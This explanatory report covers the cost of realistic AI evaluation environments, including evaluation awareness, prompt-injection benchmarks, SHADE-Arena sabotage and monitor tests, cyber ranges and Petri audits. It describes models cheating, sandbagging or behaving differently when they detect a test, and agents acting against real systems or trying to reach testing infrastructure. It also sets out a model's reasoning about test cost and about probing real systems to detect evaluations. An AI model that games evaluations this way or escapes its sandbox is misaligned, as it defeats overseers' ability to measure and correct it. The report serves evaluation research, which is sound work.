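# The safety and engineering costs of highly realistic AI test environments

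## Why evaluators want realistic tests, and the kinds of cost involved

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a task and score what it does. The companies that develop AI models run evaluations before release, as do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Most evaluations of early language models consisted of one question and one answer. Models now also read email, operate websites and write software over many steps, so evaluators test them in settings that resemble an office, a shop or a company's computer network. The *realism* of a test is how closely its setting matches the conditions in which the model would really work. Evaluators want realistic tests because models often recognise artificial ones and may behave differently in them. Realism also has drawbacks, some of which can affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

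### An office assistant and a fake mailbox

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an office could trust an AI assistant with its email. The assistant is an *agent*, an AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. The model itself only produces text, so software called the *harness* gives it instructions and a list of tools, carries out its requests to open or send messages, and returns the results. The evaluator invents 200 messages, adds an address book and a calendar, and asks the assistant to chase unpaid invoices. The *test environment* is everything the model can see and act on, including the simulated customers who reply. All of it runs in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside, so a reminder to a customer is saved to a local file instead of being sent.

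A score from this test measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a badly designed mail tool can make a capable model look poor. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. The assistant may report sending five reminders when it sent only two, and an evaluator can catch that only if the environment includes an outbox to inspect.

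UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts sandbox isolation along three axes: the tools a model gets, the barrier between the sandbox and its host machine, and the network connections that lead out. A test can be strict on one axis and loose on another. For example, the mailbox might run on a well-protected machine but still have an open connection to the internet.

### What a model's awareness of a test does to the result

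*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. A *tell* is a detail that reveals the test. In the mailbox, tells might include 200 messages with the same timestamp, or customers who all write in the same polished style.

Now suppose the evaluator plants a message telling the assistant to forward the payroll file to a stranger. If the assistant spots the plant and refuses, the evaluator has learned how it treats obvious plants, but the office needs to know how it would treat a real message. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool for automated audits of model behaviour, warns that evaluators may overestimate safety because a model may be more cautious in a test than in real use. Evaluators can also underestimate safety. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that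 actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

Their study also measured how well models tell tests from real use. The researchers asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models do unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly whether the transcripts were tests.

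Models seldom disclose that they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who searches transcripts for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases. In at least one case, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

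### The WARP study of browser agents

Recognizing a test affects a model's safety score only if it changes what the model does. Li, Chew and colleagues tested this in *WARP* on browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. They used four published benchmarks (standard task sets with fixed scoring) for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. One, *DoomArena* (2025), includes attackers who buy advertising space on a web page and put instructions in the text labels that describe a banner to screen readers, or in the hidden content of a pop-up. A human visitor sees nothing odd, but an agent that reads the page as text also reads the instructions.

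The WARP researchers collected 4,608 runs from six leading models. When asked what the runs were for, the models classified more than half as evaluations on each of the four benchmarks. On three of them, models also mentioned unprompted that they might be in an evaluation. A share above one half is weak evidence by itself that models can distinguish tests from real use, because a model that classified everything as a test would also exceed one half. The EvalDetectBench scores are better evidence because they are based on both tests and real use.

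The study's more telling evidence came from adding an explicit cue that the run was an evaluation, which lowered the attack success rate on DoomArena by 10.9 percentage points. A cue of the same length that had nothing to do with evaluation did not produce this fall, so the most likely explanation is the cue's content, rather than extra text distracting the model from the attacker's instructions. Because the models resisted more attacks when told they were being tested, a benchmark that agents recognise will tend to make them look safer than they are.

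The study also produced a new benchmark of 50 tasks, on which attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% on unmodified DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP, another of the four benchmarks. Not all of that gap can be attributed to realism, because the new tasks lowered evaluation awareness but were also designed to be more challenging. The 10.9-point fall is a cleaner measure of the effect, though it comes from one benchmark and from an announcement more explicit than most signs that a model is being tested.

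Other experiments give more mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted and removed statements of evaluation awareness in the written reasoning of open-weight models (those anyone can download) and found at most small effects on the answers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test moved its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

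A small experiment from November 2026 again suggests a strong effect, at least for one new model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted chance to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used only one environment.

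These results mean that an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction to the score from a test that the model recognises as a test. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and on what it takes the test to be about. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies: making test environments resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing models' awareness of being tested. Only a developer controls training, and suppressing awareness by altering a model's internal activity requires access that outsiders often lack, so many evaluators are left with making the tests realistic.

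### Five steps of realism

The cheapest version of the mailbox test is **a described situation**. The evaluator writes a paragraph describing the office, the invoices and the suspicious message, and asks the model what it would do. Thousands of variants cost little to run, and nothing can escape from them. But the model only states an intention, and the evaluator has no outbox to check it against. A neat paragraph that ends in a dilemma is also a strong sign that the situation is a test.

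With **tools imitated by a language model**, the assistant can act, because a second model plays the mail program and the customers and makes up a plausible reply to whatever the assistant tries. Petri works this way, and nobody has to build a mail server. The new weakness is that the second model can make things up badly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that without enough guidance it could supply suspiciously convenient tools and replies that looked obviously fake. They distinguish test awareness that comes from the environment, such as an implausible tool reply, from test awareness that comes from the task. Evaluators have several ways to improve the imitation, which can reduce the first kind, but the second may remain because an assistant with sole charge of the payroll could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the mail program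 looks.

**Working software in a sandbox** replaces the imitation with a real mail server full of invented messages. A deleted message stays deleted, and the evaluator can inspect the outbox. Microsoft's MicroNet, which *SPIDES* (2026) introduces as a test bed for browser-agent defences, has 28 interlinked websites with 470 pages, all served locally, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. An AI model wrote the first version, and the researchers refined it several dozen times. Besides taking labour to build, a sandbox can run more smoothly than the real web. *WAREX* (2025) adds ordinary network and server failures to existing benchmarks, arguing that scores from undisturbed environments give a false sense of reliability. Working software also gives the agent a real system to probe, so flaws in the sandbox matter from this step on.

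Invented messages are rarely as untidy as real ones, so an evaluator may use **replayed real data** instead. In *resampling*, the evaluator takes a recorded exchange between an assistant and its users and runs the new model from some point within it. The requests, typing errors and half-finished threads are genuine. But a recording cannot react, so if the new model opens a message that the original assistant left unopened, a person or program has to supply the contents. The people in the record may also not have agreed to this use of their words. Traces of the earlier model can also remain. When EvalDetectBench regenerated up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, the identity of the original model still accounted for 8 to 11% of the variation in how test-like the results seemed.

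The last step is **live access**, a connection from the test to the real internet, real accounts, real people or real money. The assistant gets a working address and writes to actual customers. Testers don't have to imitate the world, and the model can find few flaws in it. *SusBench* (2025) used live access carefully to study manipulative shopping pages. Its agents visited 55 live websites, and a browser extension inserted the manipulative elements on the tester's side. Live sites change, though, so a test may not be repeatable. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks from one web benchmark had expired within a year. A more serious problem is that mistakes have real consequences. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test that gave agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have.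 In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. Several other organisations also had incidents that year.

The order runs roughly from least to most realistic, but a more realistic test is not always a better one. *WebForge* describes the choice as a three-way conflict between realism, repeatability and scale. Someone who wants to compare twenty models on equal terms may do better with a sandboxed mailbox than with a live one.

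### Three kinds of cost

The evaluator pays for **building and running the environment**, and can mostly predict the expense. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* says teams often rewrite extensive set-up code each time they design a new hacking benchmark. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, large-scale testing also needs computers to host models, a safe place for code that might be harmful, and a system that controls and records requests to the companies supplying the models. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, evaluators must repeat each task several times, which multiplies the computing power needed.

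**Harm to third parties** affects people or organisations that never agreed to take part in a test. For example, a customer might receive a demand for an invoice that never existed, or a small shop might pack an order that nobody wants. There is almost no such risk when situations are only described or a model imitates the tools, and little in a sandbox as long as it contains the agent. Replayed data puts privacy at risk, and live access exposes strangers to whatever the agent does. The evaluator may never hear of the harm, so it is easy to overlook when budgeting for a test.

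The third cost arises when **the environment becomes a path to real systems** outside the test's *scope*, the set of systems and people that the model is permitted to act on. The agent might get through a gap in the sandbox, or along a forgotten network connection, to machines that nobody meant to include. This differs from the second cost, which can arise within scope, as when an assistant with a real mailbox upsets a customer. In its account of the sandboxing toolkit, UK AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main concern at the time, and added that it increasingly ran tests of deliberate escape. Mistakes in the set-up can also lead a model to try to reach systems outside the test. UK AISI reports that during one hacking test, which a configuration error had made unsolvable, a model tried to reach the institute's own testing infrastructure by running code on an outside internet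 service, though it did no damage.

An evaluator can often trade one cost for another. Testing an agent in a real shop avoids the months of work needed to build a convincing copy, but the shopkeeper then has to deal with the agent's errors.

### Tests of ability and tests of behaviour

How much realism a test needs, and how dangerous that realism is, depends on what the test measures. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, while propensity tests, such as the one with the planted payroll message, measure what it does when it has options.

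A capability test has to be as difficult as the real task. A model that recognizes the test still has to complete the task, so recognizing it distorts the result less, provided the model neither holds back nor cheats. *Production safeguards*, the classifiers, instructions and monitors that a company puts around a model it offers to customers, can interfere with these tests. This happened by accident in the MicroNet experiments, where safety classifiers blocked some responses from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 to attachments that contained passwords or phishing messages, and the models lost marks for reasons unrelated to skill. Evaluators who want to know the full extent of a dangerous ability therefore often switch the safeguards off.

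Propensity tests depend much more than capability tests on the model believing the situation is real. They usually require giving the model only limited powers, since an assistant without internet access can still show that it is willing to leak a payroll file. Hacking capability tests, by contrast, need an agent that is instructed to attack, operates under few safeguards, and sometimes has live internet access so that it has the same tools as a human intruder. A sandbox error does the most harm in these tests, where the model's belief that the situation is real improves the measurement least.

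## Building a simulated company: software, colleagues and email archives

To test an agent in an office with real software, an evaluator first has to build the office. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project in detail, including the labour it took. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, built a simulated software start-up in which the agent is an employee. The agent has to browse internal websites, write code, fill in forms and ask colleagues for information.

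### The office programs and the colleagues

The agent works in a sandboxed Linux workspace with a browser, a code editor and a command line. Alongside it, the researchers set up four open-source programs that real companies use: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking tasks and RocketChat for messages. They hosted all four themselves, so no outside company could change them and the researchers could reset each one to the same starting data.

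The team saved labour by using existing programs instead of writing an office suite. They also gave the start-up real open-source projects as its products, such as the graph database JanusGraph, so much of the code and project history already existed. They wrote the remaining documents themselves, drawing on their experience of the jobs involved.

A language model plays the other employees. Each has a profile with a name, role, responsibilities and projects, and the agent reaches them through RocketChat. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every colleague in every experiment, so differences in scores could not come from some agents having more helpful co-workers. They estimated that an exchange with a colleague cost at most 2.4 cents. When they examined the 41 tasks that involve colleagues, they found only one run in which a colleague's behaviour caused a problem, and they traced it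 to ambiguous instructions. Most of these conversations are only a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves little room for a colleague to contradict itself.

Working software also allows actions nobody planned for. In one run, the agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it changed another user's name to that person's. A written description of the same office would probably not have revealed this shortcut, because it depends on a chat feature that a scenario writer would have had no reason to mention.

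### Tasks, checkpoints and 3,000 hours of work

The benchmark has 175 tasks. To choose them, the researchers started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, and looked for common, well-paid jobs that people can do at a computer. Of the tasks, 69 are in software engineering, and most of the others are in project management, human resources, administration, data science or finance.

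Each task is divided into checkpoints worth a number of points. In one, the agent has to move unfinished work items into the next planning period, notify the people responsible, run a script that measures how much of the code has tests, upload a report and revise it after feedback from a simulated manager. Usually a small program inspects the state of the office to see whether the agent passed each checkpoint. In 51 tasks a language model helps with the grading, because a simple program cannot always judge a written report. The score for a task is

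score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In the planning example, an agent that earned 4 of the 8 points would score 0.25. The formula gives some credit for partial work but reserves half the marks for finishing.

Creating the tasks took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 person-hours, or roughly 17 hours per task. Xu and colleagues report that some of the more complex tasks took over ten hours each to design, implement, test and verify. If only the complex tasks took that long, the 17-hour average must include a good deal of shared work. Some of the time went to checking the tasks. Contributors had to show with screenshots that a correct solution earned full marks, the lead authors reviewed the code, and someone who had not written the task checked its scoring at the end.

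Running the tests was much cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model in the paper, cost about $4.20 in computing per task, or around $735 for one pass through all 175 tasks. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the labour would have cost $150,000, about as much as 200 such passes.

The researchers still left out some kinds of realism. They favoured straightforward tasks because a program had to be able to grade them, and they lacked the resources to measure how well human professionals would do. The office also contains obvious signs that it is a test. The web addresses in the sample tasks include the name of the benchmark, and the company's staff list describes the agent as an employee "being tested" and assigns it every role and project. None of this matters much for testing whether an agent can complete a tax form, but testing whether it would leak the payroll would require renaming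 the company and rewriting a fair amount of its paperwork.

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the paper's tasks, and the researchers concluded that long, difficult tasks were beyond the systems of the time. Scores on another simulated office show how quickly such conclusions become outdated. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent in March 2024 completed 43% of that benchmark's tasks and did accidental harm, such as emailing the wrong person, on 26% of all tasks. By June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 89% and took a harmful action on 2.5%. Newer environments are harder partly because their tasks involve more programs at once. In *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated user's computer, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of 184 tasks perfectly, but three of the six models tested did not perfectly complete any task involving seven or more applications.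 Each added application also gives the builder another set of records to keep consistent with the rest.

### Why email is hard to fake

That agreement is hardest to achieve in a mailbox, because messages often refer to one another. A reply has to come after the message it answers and quote it correctly. An attached invoice has to match both the total in the email and the entry in the accounts. If the head of sales resigns in March, only someone who doesn't read announcements should ask for her approval in April, and that person should have missed other announcements too.

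The work of checking a simulated mailbox for contradictions grows faster than the number of messages. A mailbox of 200 messages has 19,900 pairs that could contradict each other, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million. Most pairs are unrelated, but the evaluator cannot know in advance which ones an agent will compare. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, an undated essay on the limits of testing AI before release, likens the problem to writing fiction, where the writer has to keep track of everything but a reader needs to find only one plot hole.

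Developers can use a real email archive instead of inventing one. The best known came from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission obtained the company's email during an investigation and published it in 2003. The version that researchers commonly use has about half a million messages from some 150 people, many of them senior managers. It contains details that are hard to invent, such as private jokes, forgotten threads and differences in how people write to their bosses and their friends.

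The Enron archive has serious drawbacks, though. Enron's employees never agreed to have their correspondence published, and it includes family and medical matters. The maintainers of the research version removed some messages after employees objected, but copies of earlier versions had already spread. The common version lacks the attachments, which an office test often needs. The archive also does little to hide that the environment is a test, because it has been online for more than twenty years and is part of the Pile, an open collection of training text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. A model trained on it may recognise the people and know what happened to the company. Changing the names would help only if the evaluator changed them everywhere, including in nicknames and signatures, and even then the messages would describe an energy company in 2001.

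Using a less familiar company avoids the problem of recognition. The data vendor Turing does this in CompanyBench, its test of office agents, which is based on real enterprises. The evaluator then needs the company's permission and has to remove personal details without breaking the connections that make the records useful.

### Synthetic mailboxes in SHADE-Arena

The alternative is to invent everything, as *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues) does to measure whether an agent can sabotage its user without being noticed. It has 17 pairs of tasks, each made up of an ordinary main task and a harmful side task. In one pair, the agent has to read ten employees' inboxes and improve their spam filters, while secretly adding a rule that deletes warnings about unrecognised logins. A second model, the monitor, reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it looks.

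Kutasov and colleagues built SHADE-Arena by expanding AgentDojo, an existing set of environments, to more than 340 tools and over 30 components such as inboxes, file stores and phones. They added synthetic data, which in some environments exceeds 100,000 tokens. That many tokens is perhaps 75,000 words, or 500 emails of 150 words each, so even a large SHADE-Arena environment has about a thousandth as many messages as the Enron archive. They still report that every environment needed substantial manual engineering. They read tens of transcripts to check that agents understood both tasks and made a real attempt at them, and they prepared at least one successful attack for each pair of tasks to prove that success was possible.

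This realism was meant to test the monitor, not to fool the agent. To reduce refusals, the researchers told the agent that it was in a mock environment, but they did not tell the monitor. The volume of data mattered because sabotage is harder to spot among dozens of ordinary actions than in a small, tidy mailbox. An environment with five emails would have been cheaper to build, but it would have made the monitor look better than it was. A study of whether agents choose to sabotage would instead need data that still looks real when the agent examines it, and much of SHADE-Arena's data might not.

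Complexity also makes the results slower to check. When the researchers asked people to do the monitor's job on 32 transcripts, each reading took an average of 103 minutes, and the people did worse than the best AI monitors.

### A company network built to be attacked

A simulated organisation can also consist mainly of computers, as in a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks and defences. UK AISI uses one called The Last Ones, which represents a company's internal network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal passwords, move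 from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software works along the way. The evaluators group the steps into nine milestones so they can score incomplete attacks.

Before the institute had ranges, it relied on *capture-the-flag exercises*, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. These are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two strings of text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a member of the institute's staff, explained why they were no longer enough. A typical exercise has a handful of Linux systems that can all connect to one another, so a quick scan reveals nearly everything. A real company also has Windows machines, barriers between parts of the network, and many computers that don't help an attacker get further. Designers leave these out of games for human players because exploring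 them is dull, but an AI attacker may get stuck on them.

To reproduce it, the institute decided to run many virtual machines on its own physical servers, which gives it close control over the network and lets it include several operating systems. Ghanem described the harder part as spreading clues through the network so that they form a coherent story. For example, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the company is organised. Software can generate a range by combining stock weaknesses, but it tends to lose the connections between machines, much as it does between messages in a mailbox.

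The work also needs scarce skills. Ghanem suggested that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably the right use of their time. The institute brought in outside specialists from the security company SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute's thanks for help in designing and building the ranges.

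The Last Ones has a realistic layout, but AISI notes that it has no active defenders, lacks defensive tools that companies often have, and does not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. The agent also starts inside the network, so a success shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended company once someone has given it access. The design does not require an internet connection, although AISI has run hacking tests with one.

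Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range's full attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The institute now plans ranges with monitoring and active defence, because ranges without them will no longer separate the strongest models from one another, but this requires evaluators to build the defenders as well.

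### What a copy of workplace software costs

AI companies also buy simulated workplaces, mostly for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This requires working software, tasks and a way to grade them, just as an office test does. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. One person at a supplier estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarks.

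A copy of an ordinary website cost about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering. The range for tasks is the best supported of these figures because several interviewees agreed on it. It is also consistent with TheAgentCompany, where the 17 hours of work per task would cost between $200 and $2,000 at wages of about $12 to $117 an hour.

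Much cheaper copies exist because an AI model can now write a plausible website in an afternoon. One researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many suppliers build sites this way, and that the results are buggy and useless. The repeated refinement of Microsoft's MicroNet suggests that AI may have made the first draft nearly free but left most of the checking to people.

Sellers charge roughly four to five times as much for exclusive use. If the $300,000 figure is for a shared copy, a private one would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million. A private copy is worth paying for in an evaluation because a developer may have already trained its model for thousands of runs in the shared one. The model might then do unusually well there or recognise the environment.

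The price per test falls quickly with reuse. SemiAnalysis describes the website copies as one-time purchases that developers keep for later models, and Barber and Denain note that one copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. Suppose an evaluator buys the $300,000 copy and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, for a total of $600,000, or $2,000 per task. If the evaluator tests 20 models five times on every task, construction costs $20 per run. Some researchers also save money on tasks by generating them with software. *SkillHorizon* (2026) has 1,050 generated tasks across seven business environments, an average of 150 each.

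### Keeping the office running

Every run has to start from a restored copy of the simulated company, because agents delete files, send messages and rename their simulated colleagues. TheAgentCompany includes code that sets up each task and cleans up after it. Without a reset, an agent might find the finished report that an earlier agent left behind.

Running the software locally keeps tasks from changing or disappearing, a problem that the vendor Steel.dev warns of in WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live websites. But if the simulated office is never updated, its programs fall behind the versions that companies use, its calendar stops at a date in the past, and attackers learn about more of its security flaws.

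Some parts cannot be frozen. TheAgentCompany's simulated colleagues depend on a commercial model, and when the provider retires it, the maintainer has to choose a replacement and check whether the tasks have become easier. The harness changes too. Xu and colleagues needed a newer version for the newer models, which may explain part of the difference between old and new scores. When Harbor's team adapted the benchmark to its own evaluation framework, it ran comparison tests to check that results still matched. Its version lists 174 tasks instead of 175, a small difference that anyone comparing scores across the two versions has to account for.

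Other people can benefit from this upkeep. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) based a different benchmark on TheAgentCompany's programs and data, so its researchers did not have to build another simulated company. The benchmark tests agents that have to choose from a very large set of tools.

Answers also leak. As Ghanem pointed out, people who play capture-the-flag exercises for sport publish their solutions. A model may have read these in training or may look them up during a test. Barber and Denain describe a subtler leak in programming tasks, where a model can inspect later versions of the code and find the fix a human eventually made. Keeping tasks secret helps, but then outsiders cannot check them. Kutasov and colleagues compromised by publishing five of their 17 task pairs and offering the others on request.

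### The price of a test as evidence

Fixing every known sign that a test environment is fake would still leave the model one clue, which is how much the situation would have cost to fake. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* makes this argument about a capable model that has harmful goals, plans ahead and roughly understands how developers test models. Such a model would behave well until it found strong evidence that an opportunity to act on its goals was real. Even without spotting a mistake in the environment, it could estimate the cost of faking what it sees and judge whether any evaluator would pay that much.

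A single question about seizing power takes a minute to write, so a model that receives one should assume it is a test. It would be enormously expensive for an outsider to fabricate a developer's entire internal network, with years of consistent research data and experiments that actually run. The essay's central conjecture is that important work usually requires a lot of real information, so the situations where misbehaviour would do the most damage are also the hardest to fake.

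A made-up example shows how the arithmetic works. An evaluator has $1 million to spend on tests of one situation, and the same situation really occurs 900 times. At $10,000 per test, the budget buys 100 tests, so 100 of the 1,000 occurrences are tests and the chance that any one of them is a test is 10%. At $10 per test, the budget buys 100,000, and the chance is about 99%. In general,

chance of a test = T ÷ (T + R)

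where T is the number of tests and R is the number of real occurrences.

The calculation assumes that the model knows the budget, the price and the number of real cases, that the evaluator spends the whole budget on this one situation, and that tests and real cases look exactly alike. It also assumes that each test is bought separately. The results depend heavily on these assumptions.

| Illustrative case, with a budget of $1 million | Convincing tests | Real cases | Chance of a test |
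|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| $10 per test | 100,000 | 900 | 99% |
| $10 per test, but only 1 in 1,000 is convincing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| $10 per test, in a common situation | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| $10,000 per test, in a situation that really occurs once | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| One $300,000 environment, then $10 per run | 70,000 | 900 | 99% |

Quality matters as much as price. If only one in a thousand cheap tests looks real, the model can dismiss the rest, and the evaluator is back at 10%. This is the main objection to relying on large numbers of cheap scenarios written by models. Rare situations need fewer tests, and a hundred expensive ones are plenty for a situation that will really occur once. But this helps only if the evaluator can afford at least one convincing test, and a $1 million budget can't cover a fake that costs $10 million.

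If the model's guess about the evaluator's budget could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, its estimate ranges from about 1% to 53% for the expensive tests and from 92% to 99.9% for the cheap ones. It can therefore reach a fairly confident conclusion about the cheap tests with little information about the evaluator's finances.

An evaluator can spread the cost of a convincing simulated company over many runs, as long as the model cannot recognise that company. After paying $300,000 for the company, the evaluator can spend the remaining $700,000 on 70,000 runs, and the chance of a test returns to 99%. But once the model has trained in the company or read about it in a paper, it can attribute all 70,000 runs to that company and treat unfamiliar ones as real. The evaluator therefore needs several different companies, and at $300,000 each the budget covers only three. Generating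 many tasks helps less if they are all set in the same few companies.

The best chance of a test depends on the evaluator's goal. A 10% chance is better than 99% for seeing how a model behaves when it believes a situation is real, and a costly simulated company is valuable for this purpose because few people would build one. Large numbers of convincing tests are better for discouraging misbehaviour in real use, because the evaluator then wants the model to suspect a test everywhere. Even a few might be enough against a very cautious model. If a model would misbehave only when 99.99% sure that a situation was real, a single convincing test among 900 real cases would stop it, because it could never be more than about 99.9% sure. A model with more to gain, or less to lose from being caught, would misbehave when less sure.

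The essay includes no experiment showing that current models reason about cost this way, and it acknowledges that nobody has a formal account of how the cost of a convincing test grows with task complexity. It also describes how a model could gather more evidence in a way that would endanger other people. The model could do something an evaluator would not be allowed to permit, such as sending spam or probing real systems, and see whether anything stopped it.

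The amount of work also depends on who builds the test. An academic who wanted to test whether a model would sabotage the development of its successor would have to invent an AI company, while a real AI company already has the code, the data and the staff conversations. The essay considers tests built from such real material the most promising response to the problem. They still need some staging, because the model's actions must not have real effects. In the essay's example, a researcher who tests models on a real grant proposal after submitting it has to hide the confirmation email and hope that the model does not notice that the deadline has passed.

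## Scenarios written by models and replays of real conversations

An evaluator who cannot spend thousands of hours building a simulated company can avoid most of that work by having a language model invent a realistic setting or by using a new model to replay real conversations. Making invented scenarios more believable takes a lot of computing, however, and the scenarios can drift away from what the evaluator wanted to test. Replays use the private conversations of people who were trying to get something done and had no test in mind.

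### How a Petri audit works

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher starts with a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to test, such as whether an office assistant will leak a payroll file. One model, the auditor, turns the seed into a full scenario by writing the standing instructions for the model under test (the target) and imitating the users and tools. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other misconduct.

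An ordinary audit costs about a dollar in computing. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company passed the tool's development to an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

Petri's main weakness is that targets often recognise the scenarios as tests. Researchers had already met this problem with scenarios written in advance. In *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, Ivanov and Kadochnikov (2025) tried to disguise a set of tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In these tests, a model learns that its company's managers have a different goal from its own, and that it could switch off the monitoring that constrains it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the probability that each scenario was a test, and an editor model rewrote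 the scenario to remove the details that had revealed this. The estimates started between 0.9 and 0.98. After three to five rewrites they were no lower, and the scenarios had changed so much that they barely worked as tests.

Making the prompts longer, softening the dilemmas and adding typing errors brought Claude's estimates down to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the researchers' own real prompts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.35. Claude's explanations show why editing achieved so little, since 97% mentioned a direct contradiction between the model's instructions and 89% mentioned threats against the model. The test was about that contradiction, so the editor had to keep it. When the editor did not have to keep it, the judge began to accept the scenarios as real. The estimates may understate the progress. One reader with experience of similar work replied that Claude's estimates tend to jump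 between high and low values, so a small fall could mean that a scenario was getting close to convincing.

### Cheaper improvements to Petri

In January 2026, Anthropic added a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Staff also edited the seeds by hand, adding background so that the auditor had less to make up. Together these changes reduced stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But they also made opportunities to misbehave appear later and among more routine material, and some targets missed them. A transcript without misbehavior could therefore mean either that the target had passed up an opportunity or that it hadn't noticed one.

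Two months later, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. They measured the effect with the *realism win rate*, which is how often a judge model fails to pick out the audit when shown one audit transcript and one transcript of real use. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge cannot tell them apart. The real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests that gave a coding agent an impossible task and a chance to cheat. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

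The same material barely raised the win rate in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The rate stayed near 0% until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real material then raised it only to 19.3%. Souly and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with an improved harness. Their ordinary coding tasks became nearly indistinguishable from real use, but models still picked out the sabotage scenarios.

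### Critique refinement

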